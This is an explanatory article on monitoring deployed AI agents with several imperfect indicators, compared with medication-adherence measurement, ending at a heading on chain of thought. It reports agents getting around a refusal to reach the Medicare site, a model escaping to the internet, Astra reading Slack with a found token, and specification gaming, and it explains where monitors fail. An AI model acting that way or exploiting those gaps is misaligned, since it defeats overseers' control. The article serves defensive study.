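# Monitoring deployed AI systems with several imperfect measures of behaviour

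## Compliance, indicators and the two kinds of error

An AI agent is a system, usually running on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by itself. It may search the web, write and run code, send messages or operate other software on somebody's behalf. Developers test agents before release, but they cannot test every situation that users will create, and the same agent can act differently when it receives the same request twice. Developers and the organisations that deploy agents therefore keep measuring behaviour after release. Much of this measurement is meant to show whether the agent follows its instructions and rules.

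No single measure reliably shows whether a system has complied. An activity log may have gaps, and a system's own account of its work may be false. A classifier, which is a program that sorts behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, will pass some violations and flag some harmless conduct. Monitoring programmes therefore use several measures that fail in different ways. Each measure is an *indicator*, and a set of indicators used to make a single judgement is a *portfolio*. A *monitor* is the program, AI model or person that reads one or more indicators and returns a verdict or a score.

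### What an AI system can comply with

The most immediate standard is what the user asked for. If a user tells an agent to correct one file and it also rewrites three others, it has violated its instructions, even if the other changes were improvements.

The developer's rules take priority over the user's wishes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one published set of rules, the Model Spec, which ranks instructions in a "chain of command" from OpenAI, through the businesses that build products on its models, to the individual user. Some rules are hard, meaning that neither businesses nor users can override them. The model should refuse to help with a bomb, for example, whoever asks. Other rules are defaults, which hold until somebody with the authority changes them. One default forbids abusive language, but the model should generally write a mocking "roast"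 if a user asks for one. The same output can therefore comply with the rules in one conversation and break them in another, and a monitor that reads only the output cannot tell the two cases apart.

Limits of authorisation matter more as agents gain access to accounts and networks. In October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) tried to define these limits in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document concerns "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit policies by which its operator sets the scope of the task or maintains human oversight. Their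 examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders. They exclude actions that an attacker directed, for instance by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

That exclusion suits an agency that sorts incidents by cause. But a monitor often has only the action to go on, so for measurement it works better to define *non-compliance* as behaviour that breaks a stated instruction, rule or limit of authority, whatever the motive. This definition covers cases where an agent breaks its operator's rules by obeying a planted instruction, but not breaches of unwritten policies.

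The law is another standard. It binds the people and companies behind a system, but the system's actions can cause them to break it. OpenAI's hard rules include prohibitions on violating the law. Because laws differ between countries, the same action may be legal for one customer but not for another.

All of these standards can be vague, and vagueness limits what any indicator can measure. OpenAI concedes that "be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated several hundred thousand requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values. In one, a user asks for a punchy paragraph, with no caveats, promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs. Five OpenAI models answered samples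 of these requests. Three AI models, each from a different company, then received the complete Model Spec and judged every answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

Any two of the judges agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same rules. Among the requests that had divided the OpenAI models most sharply, a majority vote of the judges found all five models at fault on 9.7%. With the same answers and rules, the figure rose to 49.4% when an objection from any one judge was enough. Zhang and colleagues chose these requests for their difficulty, so judges would probably agree more often on routine work, but hard cases are also where verdicts are most needed.

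Authorisation has the same weakness. OpenAI disclosed in autumn 2026 that one of its agents, assigned to summarise public data on medical spending, had gained access to the Australian Medicare website by trying another route after a refusal. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that the system should have treated the second attempt as a red flag. But trying again is also ordinary troubleshooting, and only a written limit distinguishes that from a breach. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," Arora said. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to give agents instructions that clearly identify the task's scope and restrictions. Such instructions improve the measurement as well as the agent's conduct.

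Rules also change. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour, and testing older models against newer policies slightly affects their published compliance scores. A violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the rules was used.

### The state of monitoring practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), published as NIST report AI 800-4, is the fullest official survey of the field. It defines the post-deployment period as the time after a system enters at least partial working operation, and monitoring as any type of measurement in that period, "potentially 'continuous'", such as tracking, evaluation or data collection. The definition covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, so it excludes studies of how AI spreads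 through the economy. The report derives six categories from three practitioner workshops and 87 papers.

| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? |
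| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

"Compliance" in this scheme mainly concerns laws, standards and guidelines, which is narrower than following every kind of instruction and rule. An agent that ignores its user would fit better under functionality, and Rao and colleagues place deceptive behaviour, including attempts to subvert a monitor, under security. If an organisation assigned each category to a separate team, it could easily end up with nobody who sees all the non-compliance.

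Rao and colleagues judged that best practices, validated methods and common terminology were "nascent". Practitioners told them that it was often unclear what to monitor, and that they lacked data with known correct answers for checking their tools. One participant said that recording uncertainty in monitoring results was "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". These are experts' opinions taken from workshop notes, and nobody has yet surveyed actual practice on a comparable scale.

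Later events have not overturned the judgement. In November 2026 NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring and evidence collection among areas for future work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reported that participants discussed the need for consistent terms for classifying incidents. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the NIST centre that produced AI 800-4 has since changed its name, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

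### Three jobs that need different evidence

Organisations use the word "monitoring" for at least three jobs, and evidence that suffices for one can be nearly worthless for another.

One job of a monitor is to catch a single violation in time to act. The monitor has to receive the relevant activity early, and someone has to be able to stop the agent. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a monitor flagged a model's escape to the live internet within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Such a monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false, as long as reviewers can review them all.

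Monitoring can also be used to estimate how often violations happen. The choice of cases matters far more for this than speed. The estimate needs sessions drawn at random, a careful verdict on each, and some knowledge of how often those verdicts are wrong. Past alarms are not a suitable sample because they include only the violations that the monitor was able to recognise. The costly alternative is to search everything. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI was searching 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to try to establish the extent of its agents' unauthorised access after it was too late to prevent it.

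The most demanding job is to support a claim that violations are rare. An absence of alarms is weak support, since a monitor that cannot detect violations also raises no alarms. Suppose that reviewers examine *n* sessions drawn at random and find no violation. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To support a claim that fewer than one session in 10,000 contains a violation, at the usual 95% confidence, the reviewers need about 30,000 clean sessions, assuming they recognise every violation. If they recognise only half, they need about 60,000. If they cannot recognise a certain type of violation at all, no number of clean sessions can show that it is rare.

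### Misses, false alarms and bias

A monitor can err by passing a real violation or by flagging a compliant case. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real violations that it flags, and its *miss rate* is the share that it passes. Its *specificity* is the share of compliant cases that it passes, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share that it flags. The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are real violations, and it is a property of the traffic rather than the monitor.

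Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which cases were violations. In practice, an organisation relies on a *reference standard*, the best available determination of the truth, such as a close reading of the full record by specialists. Reference standards also contain errors. Zhang and colleagues used the majority vote of their three AI judges to decide which answers were compliant, but the judges agreed only moderately with one another, which shows how unreliable such a standard can be.

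Errors also differ in whether they cancel out. *Random error* goes in both directions, so a judge that is slightly too harsh on some sessions is slightly too lenient on others, and the average over many sessions is close to right. *Bias* shifts scores in the same direction every time, so adding sessions or repeating the scoring only gives a more precise wrong answer. *SpecEval* (2025), which compared three AI judges scoring how well models follow their developers' published rules, found bias of this kind. Gemini 2.0 Flash was lenient towards nearly every model under every set of rules, while GPT-4.1 tended to be strict. Both also gave slightly higher scores to their own outputs under their own company's rules. The gaps were small, at most a little over 0.09 on the scoring scale, but large enough to reorder models with similar scores.

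Random error directly makes single violations harder to catch, because each session is judged only once and the error can't be averaged out. Bias is the bigger problem when estimating a rate.

### A million sessions

The base rate has a stronger effect on alarms than most people expect. If 100 of 1,000,000 agent sessions contain a real violation, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate will, on average, catch 90 of the violations and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

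| | Real violation | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the session | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Monitor passes the session | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor catches 90 of the 100 violations and raises 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, or 0.9%. In general, the share of alarms that are real equals

(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

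The monitor is still useful. A session picked at random has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a violation, while a flagged session has a chance of about one in 112. But a reviewer who spends five minutes on each flagged session would need about 840 hours to find the 90 real cases, and would miss the ten that the monitor didn't flag.

Better sensitivity would barely help, because even a monitor that caught every violation would have only 100 real alarms among 10,099. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms beside the 90 real ones, so nearly half of all alarms would be real. The original monitor would do about as well in traffic where one session in a hundred contained a violation. A company that tests its monitor on examples rich in violations can therefore greatly overestimate the share of alarms that will be real in use.

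The same monitor does much worse at the other two jobs. It raises alarms on 1.01% of sessions, about a hundred times the true violation rate, so the alarm rate is a very misleading estimate of the violation rate. Correcting for known error rates would help little, because the violations add so few alarms. A million sessions with no violations would produce about 10,000 alarms, compared with 10,089 here. Chance alone moves that total by about 100 in either direction, and a false-alarm rate of 1.01% instead of 1% would also add about 100. The alarm count therefore cannot distinguish a fleet with 100 violations from one with none, even though the monitor caught 90 of the 100.

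If the first monitor checks only the agent's actions, a second could check the agent's stated reasoning or a log that the agent cannot edit. This might clear most of the 9,999 false alarms or expose some of the ten missed violations. How much the second monitor helps depends on whether it makes errors on different sessions from the first. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred of the sessions behind those false alarms, about 100 false alarms would remain, but if it wrongly flagged the same unusual but innocent sessions as the first, nearly all 9,999 would remain. The programme also has to decide how to combine the two results. Compared with using the first monitor alone, raising an alarm when either monitor flags a session catches more violations but gives reviewers more false alarms, while requiring both to flag it has the opposite effect.

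## Measuring whether patients take their medicine

Medical researchers have long checked one fallible measure against another. Most patients take their pills at home, unseen by doctors or nurses, so researchers have to use indirect evidence to infer *adherence*, the extent to which a patient's behaviour matches the agreed treatment. Errors in this inference matter because non-adherence is common. *Medication Adherence Measurement in Chronic Diseases* (Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao, 2025) reports that about half of patients with chronic conditions do not take their medicine as prescribed.

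Patients can also fail to adhere in different ways. One never starts the treatment, another skips doses or takes them at the wrong hour, and another stops after two months. Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao attribute part of the disagreement between measures to these differences, because each measure detects some kinds of failure better than others.

### Five measures and their errors

The cheapest way to measure adherence is to ask the patient. Self-report has one advantage: the patient knows whether she swallowed the pill. But it leaves out whatever she forgets or would rather not admit, and it usually overstates adherence. Liu, Miller and colleagues (2006) write in *A Practical Method to Calibrate Self-Reported Adherence to Antiretroviral Therapy* that it "grossly overestimates" true adherence.

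The size of the error depends on the question. Mourath and Fohlin (2026), in *Adherence to oral antineoplastic agents, an overview and meta-analysis*, list a study of 169 leukaemia patients in which adherence was 68% on one questionnaire and 95% on a visual scale. In *Measuring adherence to antiretroviral therapy in children and adolescents in western Kenya*, 97% of caregivers told clinicians at routine visits that the child had missed no doses, but only 83% said so when asked about the past 30 days. Many questionnaires also combine answers about forgetting, beliefs and obstacles into a total that does not show how many tablets the patient took. Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao report that, against objective measures, one common questionnaire has a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 78%, and another has a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 64%. Each therefore misclassifies between about a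 fifth and two-fifths of adherent patients, and a similar share of non-adherent ones.

A pill count measures adherence without relying on the patient's memory. Staff subtract the number of pills left in the bottle from the number dispensed, then divide by the number the patient should have taken. If the pharmacy dispensed 30 pills for 30 days and six remain at the end, adherence is 80%. The count doesn't show when the patient took the pills, and it treats every missing pill as swallowed, although the patient may have lost it or thrown it away. Patients who know a count is coming can discard leftover pills beforehand, which is called "pill-dumping". Pill counts therefore tend to overstate adherence too.

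Some of that bias comes from scheduling the count in advance rather than from the counting itself. In *Multiple Measures Reveal Antiretroviral Adherence Successes and Challenges in HIV-Infected Ugandan Children*, staff counted pills during unannounced home visits, at intervals that varied from two to six weeks so that families could not predict them. *Excellent Adherence to Antiretrovirals in HIV+ Zambian Children Is Compromised* found higher adherence by clinic counts than by unannounced home counts. Reviewers differ on how much to trust pill counts. Mourath and Fohlin excluded studies that relied on pill counts alone from their meta-analysis. *Effect of drug reminder packaging on medication adherence* (Boeni, Spinatsch and colleagues, 2014) accepted a count as valid only if the study combined it with at least one other measure.

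Pharmacy refills show the share of days on which a patient had medicine available. Researchers can calculate this afterwards for very large populations without contacting anyone, so patients have little reason to adjust their behaviour. But patients don't always take the medicine they collect, and refill figures are often far higher than other measures. In one comparison that Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao cite, refills covered 97.8% of days while electronic monitoring of the same patients gave 42.7%. In another, the figures were 89–93% and 55–61%. Refill figures can also be too low, because a patient who has stopped treatment altogether may look like one who takes it irregularly. In *Adherence Measurement White Paper*, Kronish (2017) rates refill data as the best measure of late refilling but only an indirect measure of missed, extra or mistimed doses.

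An electronic bottle cap contains a chip that records the date and time of every opening, but it doesn't detect whether the patient swallows a pill. If a patient opens the bottle and takes nothing out, the cap overstates adherence. If she removes three doses at once to carry with her, or fills a weekly pillbox, it understates adherence, and the understatement is often the larger error. Patients who know about the cap may also take their pills more faithfully for a while, much as hospital staff wash their hands more often when somebody is watching.

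The cap also shows the pattern of adherence over time. Among the Kenyan children, adherence measured by the cap averaged 87%, but 49% of the children had at least one gap of 48 hours or more. In the Zambian study, the cap was the only measure significantly associated with *viral load*, the amount of HIV in the blood.

A drug level in blood or urine is the most direct evidence that the medicine entered the body, but it covers only a short period. A plasma test for the HIV drug tenofovir, for example, can show that somebody took a pill in about the last 48 hours. A patient who takes her pills only before clinic visits will therefore look adherent, while one who missed only the last few days will not. Levels also depend on how quickly each body processes the drug. Among the Kenyan children taking nevirapine, 14% had levels below the therapeutic range and 59% had levels above it, a spread that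 the number of doses alone would hardly explain.

To convert a drug level into a number of doses, researchers need data from people whose doses they have observed. *Adherence thresholds for emtricitabine-tenofovir disoproxil fumarate preexposure prophylaxis against HIV acquisition* describes how this works. An earlier study of men had set benchmarks for two, four and seven doses a week, each at roughly the 25th percentile of the levels measured at that dosing. About a quarter of people who take the full number of doses will therefore fall below the benchmark. Two large trials had raised doubts about whether these benchmarks applied to women, so researchers in Kenya gave women two, four or seven observed doses a week for eight weeks.

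### FEM-PrEP and VOICE

Both trials tested *pre-exposure prophylaxis*, in which people without HIV take antiretroviral drugs to avoid infection. *Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women* (Van Damme, Corneli and colleagues, 2012) reported the FEM-PrEP trial, which randomly assigned 2,120 women in Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania to a daily pill of tenofovir and emtricitabine or to a placebo. Every four weeks staff asked the women about their pill-taking, counted the returned pills and stored a blood sample.

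*Tenofovir-Based Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women* (Marrazzo, Ramjee and colleagues, 2015) reports on VOICE, a larger trial that assigned 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe to one of five daily products: tenofovir pills, the combined pills, placebo pills, a tenofovir vaginal gel or a placebo gel. Staff interviewed the women and counted returned products every month. Every three months the women also answered questions alone at a computer, and staff took blood for drug testing.

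| | FEM-PrEP | VOICE |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 95% of women usually or always took the drug | 90% of doses by interview, 88% by computer |
| Returned products | Consistent with use on 88% of days | 86% of doses |
| Drug in plasma | 35–37% of sampled uninfected women | 25–30% of samples |

The drug tests covered samples from women on the active products, since a placebo contains no drug to detect. In FEM-PrEP, Van Damme and colleagues matched each woman who became infected with three who had not, and counted at least 10 nanograms of tenofovir per millilitre as evidence of recent use. Among the uninfected women, 35% reached that level at the start of the period in which the matched infection occurred and 37% at the end, but only 24% reached it at both points. Among the infected women, the corresponding figures were 26%, 21% and 15%. In VOICE, at least half of the sampled women in each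 active group had no detectable drug in any of their quarterly plasma samples.

Neither trial found that the drugs worked. FEM-PrEP counted 33 infections in the drug group and 35 in the placebo group. The hazard ratio, which compares the two infection rates and would be 1 if the drugs had no effect, was 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.52.

What this result implies about the drug depends almost entirely on which adherence measure is right. The trial's design assumed that the drug would reduce infections by 70%. Suppose it does this only for women who take it, and that all the women face the same risk. If 88% of them took it, as the pill counts suggested, infections should have fallen by about 62%, giving a hazard ratio of about 0.38. That is well outside the interval, so the trial would be strong evidence against the assumed benefit. If only 35% took it, infections should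 have fallen by about 25%, giving a ratio of about 0.75, which the trial could easily have missed. Van Damme and colleagues concluded that low adherence had left them unable to assess the drug's effect accurately.

The Partners trial, which enrolled couples in which one person had HIV, also supports that reading. Blood tests suggested adherence of 81–83% among uninfected participants, and infections among women fell by 71% with tenofovir and 66% with the combined pill. Blood tests can therefore detect the drug when people take it, so a faulty test is unlikely to explain the low figures in FEM-PrEP and VOICE. *PrEP uptake, persistence, adherence, and effect of retrospective drug level feedback* cites a later meta-analysis that estimated 61% efficacy among women with more than 75% adherence by plasma level.

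But when a trial finds no overall benefit, drug levels alone cannot show that the product works for those who use it. In VOICE's tenofovir gel group, women with drug in their blood at the first quarterly visit became infected at a rate of 1.9 per 100 person-years, against 6.1 for those without. Women with detectable drug were also more likely to be married and over 25, characteristics that went with a lower risk of infection in the placebo groups. After Marrazzo and colleagues adjusted for those differences, the risk for women with detectable drug was still about a third of that for the others. However, they could not measure how often each woman was exposed to HIV, so the comparison cannot establish what would have happened to the women who used the gel if they had not used it.

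VOICE is the clearer warning about portfolios because its three behavioural measures agreed but shared a weakness. Returned products, interviews and computer questionnaires gave adherence estimates of 86%, 90% and 88%. A woman who wanted to appear adherent could influence all three by giving the expected answer to both the interviewer and the computer and not bringing back her unused pills, although an observer could reasonably have taken the agreement as confirmation. Marrazzo and colleagues found that fewer than half of the participants disclosed non-adherence or obstacles to using the products, and that women returned products "in a manner consistent with high adherence". They called for measures that participants cannot easily manipulate, such as monitoring drug levels during a trial.

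The three measures could agree even if the women did not coordinate their answers with the pill counts, because any common reason to appear adherent pushes all three in the same direction. Similarly, when an AI agent's final report matches a log that the agent wrote itself, the match is weak evidence that either is accurate if the agent can shape both.

*Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures in the MTN-003 (VOICE)* describes the drug-level analysis as post-trial, so the most informative measure also came too late for anyone to act on. Testing earlier would have helped, because in every active group fewer than 40% of samples from the first quarterly visit contained the drug, and 70–83% of the women without it at that visit never had it at a later visit.

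A woman whose drug levels fluctuated could still pass or fail a single test depending on the month. *Facilitators of Adherence to the Study Pill in the FEM-PrEP Clinical Trial* reports monthly drug levels for 150 randomly chosen participants. About 23% rarely or never took the pill, but levels fluctuated over time for 60%, and 55% had at least one interval of good adherence.

### Joining the measures in one score

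If measures err in opposite directions, a combination can come closer to the truth than any of them. Researchers at a public HIV clinic tried this with 108 adults taking antiretroviral drugs, followed for a total of 666 monthly intervals. They combined electronic caps, pill counts and interviews into a *composite adherence score*. They checked each measure against whether the virus became undetectable within six months of starting treatment, an outcome that patients could not change by misreporting their adherence.

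To build a score of this kind, researchers first rank the measures. Caps rank highest because they track dosing day by day, followed by pill counts and then interviews. Researchers then calibrate the measures to a common scale. When a patient has both a cap reading and a pill count for the same month, they can work out how far counts usually exceed cap readings and scale the counts down. At this clinic, counts averaged 83% and caps 63%, so a simple proportional correction would turn a count of 90% into about 68%. The calibrated count can then replace a missing cap reading. Liu and colleagues explored the same idea for self-reports, adjusting patients' answers to bring them closer to objective measurements.

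Calibrating the other measures to the cap would also copy the cap's errors, so the cap's data may need correction first. The protocol in *Increasing Antiretroviral Adherence for HIV-Positive African Americans (Project Rise)* corrects the data by asking patients how they used the cap during the previous two weeks. If a patient took out several doses at one opening, researchers adjust the dose record accordingly. The protocol reports that this correction strengthens the relationship between measured adherence and viral load. Patients' self-reports can therefore help explain why a bottle stayed shut, even if they are unreliable about missed pills.

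The clinic's composite measure put average adherence at 76%, between the averages from the caps and the pill counts. The clinic's researchers concluded that caps may understate adherence and that pill counts and interviews may overstate it. Each odds ratio below is the factor by which the odds of viral suppression rose for each 10% increase in measured adherence.

| Measure | Average adherence | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
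|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 93% | 1.35 | 0.94–1.94 |
| Pill count | 83% | 1.10 | 1.02–1.19 |
| Electronic cap | 63% | 1.13 | 1.06–1.21 |
| Composite | 76% | 1.26 | 1.16–1.37 |

A rise of three such steps on the composite would double the odds of suppression, since 1.26³ is about 2. Interviews have a larger odds ratio, but their interval includes 1, so the data are also compatible with no relationship. Interview answers probably cluster near the top of the scale, which would leave few lower-scoring patients for estimating the odds ratio. The intervals imply that the composite's estimate is roughly 5.4 standard errors from no relationship, compared with 3.6 for caps, 2.4 for pill counts and 1.6 for interviews.

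This is good evidence that the combination held information its parts lacked, but it comes from one clinic with 108 patients. The test was also possible only because HIV treatment has a measurable result. In a prevention trial, most participants stay uninfected whether or not they take the drug, so one woman's outcome is weak evidence of whether she took it.

Composites also hide disagreement between measures. If a patient's interview, pill count and cap all give 76%, she probably misses about one dose in four, and a reminder might help. Another patient has 100% by interview, 100% by count and 28% by cap. Her average is also 76%, but she either uses a pillbox, in which case nothing is wrong, or throws her pills away. A doctor who saw only the averages could not tell the two patients apart.

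Defenders of composites can answer that a score built to predict viral suppression across a group does not have to diagnose individuals, and that a clinic can keep the separate results beside it. The Project Rise correction goes further by using a likely mismatch between openings and doses as a reason to ask a question before calculating the score. These replies meet the objection only if the person making the decision looks at the separate results as well as the score.

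The method of combining adherence measures can affect the result as much as the choice of measures. *Using a composite adherence tool to assess ART response and risk factors* studied 185 Cameroonian women after a year of HIV treatment. It found high adherence in 81.1% by pharmacy refills, 77.3% by questionnaire and 73.0% by visual scale, but only 62.7% by the composite. The share with low adherence was similar by the composite (12.4%) and the visual scale (13.5%), so the composite mainly moved women from the high category to the moderate one. Boeni and colleagues describe a trial with a larger gap, in which the composite combined refills, self-report and drug levels. After six months, patients with special packaging had collected 91% of their medicine, against 64% in the comparison group, but only 26% and 9% of patients, respectively, were adherent by the composite.

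Combining measures cannot remove an error they all share. VOICE's three behavioural measures average 88%, which is no closer to the blood results than the separate measures were. The HIV clinic's composite had a better chance of reducing the error because its cap and interviews erred in different directions.

### How researchers measure adherence now

These lessons have had a limited effect on ordinary research. Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao examined 314 studies of adherence in chronic disease published between August 2019 and July 2024. Of these, 72% used self-report questionnaires and 22% used pharmacy refills. Nineteen studies, or about 6%, used electronic monitoring (the review's abstract gives 2.5%), and only four used biological tests. Cost and convenience explain much of the difference. Only ten studies combined subjective and objective measures in the same patients.

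Mean adherence was 70% in studies with electronic monitoring, 60% in those with refill data and only 54% in those with common self-report tools. This order seems to contradict the findings above, but the studies differed in their patients, diseases and definitions of adherence. With some questionnaires, a patient counts as adherent only above a strict cutoff, and the cutoffs vary. On one widely used eight-point scale, many studies require a perfect score for high adherence, while a study of blood-pressure medicine accepted a six. Mourath and Fohlin's results for cancer pills also depend heavily on the definition. Patients took an estimated 84% of their doses, but only 71% of patients took the minimum share, often 80% or 90%, that studies required to class them as adherent.

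Comparisons within the same patients avoid some of these problems, and they show that even the direction of an error can change. Adherence was 94.9% by self-report and 78.2% by electronic monitoring in one study, and 89.0% and 34.4% in another. In a third, self-report was lower, at 38–39% against 70–71%. Self-report and drug tests agreed closely in one study, at over 96% and over 90%. It is therefore useful to expect self-report to overstate adherence, but researchers cannot correct for this by subtracting a constant, and a correction calculated in one clinic may make the estimate worse in the next.

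## The indicators available for a deployed AI system

In the VOICE trial, blood tests were more informative than interviews partly because a participant could not change her drug level by giving a different answer. Indicators for an AI agent similarly vary in how much the agent can control them. The agent writes some of the evidence itself, such as its final report, but may have no control over other evidence, such as another company's server records. Indicators also differ in cost, speed and typical errors.

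### Fixed rule checks and logs

A fixed rule check compares an agent's actions with a condition written in advance. Some conditions, such as a ban on payments above $10,000 without human approval, concern a single action. A program can apply such a rule before the payment goes through, almost instantly and at almost no cost.

Other rules concern the order of events. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) checks these with linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. A labeller, which can be a language model, reads each step of the agent's work and records which relevant events have happened. A program then rewrites the rule to state what the rest of the log must satisfy. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from shipping a product until the customer's payment is confirmed. If the payment is confirmed first,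 the rule requires nothing further and the program returns "satisfied". If the agent ships first, no later event can undo the violation, so the program returns "violated" and lists the steps responsible. Until either happens, it returns "not violated or satisfied yet".

Alamdari and colleagues prove that both final verdicts are correct whenever the labels are correct. Mistakes therefore come from the labeller or the rule. The monitor can never report a violation of a rule that the agent must "eventually" pay every valid invoice, because the agent could still pay after the log ends. An operator who wants an alarm has to add a deadline to the rule.

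The alternative is to give a language model the whole log and ask which rules the agent broke. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches on logs from simulated delivery, cooking and science tasks. Even with a small model as the labeller, their method matched or beat much larger models acting as judges. The judges were less accurate when related events were further apart and when there were more rules. The researchers determined the right answers by running their own program on perfect labels. That is reasonable for rules with an exact logical form, but the result does not extend to rules such as "be honest". A rule check will also miss any harmful action that the rules' author did not anticipate.

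Network and system logs supply many of the events that such rules need. An operating system can record which files an agent opened and which commands it ran, and a network gateway can record which outside addresses it contacted. The records are most trustworthy when a separate machine keeps them, since an agent with administrator rights could otherwise edit them or disable logging. Recording is fast, but searching the records can be slow and expensive, as OpenAI found when it had to search 50 petabytes of data.

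Logs also give little information about whether an action was permitted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a user asked Astra, then the company's most capable public model, to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a running service's secret token and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat system, although the user had not clearly allowed this. Slack's log would probably have attributed those requests to the service, which was authorized to make them. An alarm on every unusual connection would catch more cases like this, but it would also flag much ordinary troubleshooting.

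### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier takes a single request, answer or proposed command as input and returns a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Because it processes so little text, it can usually finish before the system answers or acts. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the agent's restricted workspace. If it classifies a command as unsafe, it blocks the command and instructs the agent not to try anything similar.

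Many of the classifier's errors also occur because it reads so little. Requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble those security staff make when defending a network, so a strict classifier will obstruct the defenders. In other cases no single message is suspicious. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent becomes clear only from the whole exchange. A classifier that scores each message separately would tend to miss that intent.

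Input classifiers are less useful for monitoring the agent's own compliance, because they can detect a user's request for something forbidden but not an agent's action that nobody requested. Output classifiers can detect the action but may lack the information needed to determine whether the user authorised it.

Larger classifiers cost more to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using a language model as capable as the one being monitored to check every interaction could double the cost of running the system.

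### Language models that read whole transcripts

A transcript monitor is a language model that reads the task, the agent's messages, its actions and their results, and judges whether the agent misbehaved. It can apply rules written in ordinary language and take earlier permissions into account. Longer transcripts take more compute to judge, and the verdict often comes after the action. OpenAI nevertheless monitors all of Astra's external work with tools this way, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as "significant compute cost".

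The largest set of published error rates comes from *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark contains 3,010 cases in pairs, with one acceptable response and one violation for each task. Of these, 1,172 concern safety and permissions, including harmful answers and insecure code. Another 962 concern sycophancy and bias, where a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt suggests a wrong one. The other 876 concern specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole to appear successful, for example by writing code that produces the expected test results without solving the problem.

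Twenty-two language models acted as monitors. Their miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and those that missed fewer violations tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). The models generally detected safety violations most easily. Many missed sycophancy, probably because its influence is spread through the reasoning and no single sentence reveals it.

Yang and colleagues also varied the instructions, asking each monitor for only a verdict, a verdict with quoted evidence, or only a verdict after a few labelled examples. Each cell in the table below gives the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate.

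| Monitor | Verdict only | With quoted evidence | After labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

Asking for evidence reduced misses in all four monitors but raised false alarms in three. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the sensitivity helps distinguish a better monitor from one that only flags more, because the difference is zero for a monitor that flags at random. When asked for evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.49 to 0.35 on this measure, while Qwen3-14B rose from 0.31 to 0.44. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompts mainly trade one kind of error for the other. That fits most of these figures, but the Qwen result suggests operators should test each prompt with the model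 they intend to use.

A false-alarm rate of 36% would mean about 360,000 false alarms in a million compliant sessions. Ordinary traffic should produce far fewer, because the benchmark's acceptable cases come from the same tasks as its violations, and many of those tasks invite misconduct. Some of the labels may also be wrong. For harmful questions, Yang and colleagues treated the response that human raters preferred as acceptable, even though both responses could be bad. They also tested mostly inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better.

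Training a monitor on known violations helped it detect only similar ones. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on insecure code and other safety violations in programming tasks, and its miss rate for those violations fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%, and it was still 70% when the model was trained on all 153,581 of their examples. An operator who measured only the familiar violations would have concluded that the monitor had greatly improved.

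### Reading the chain of thought

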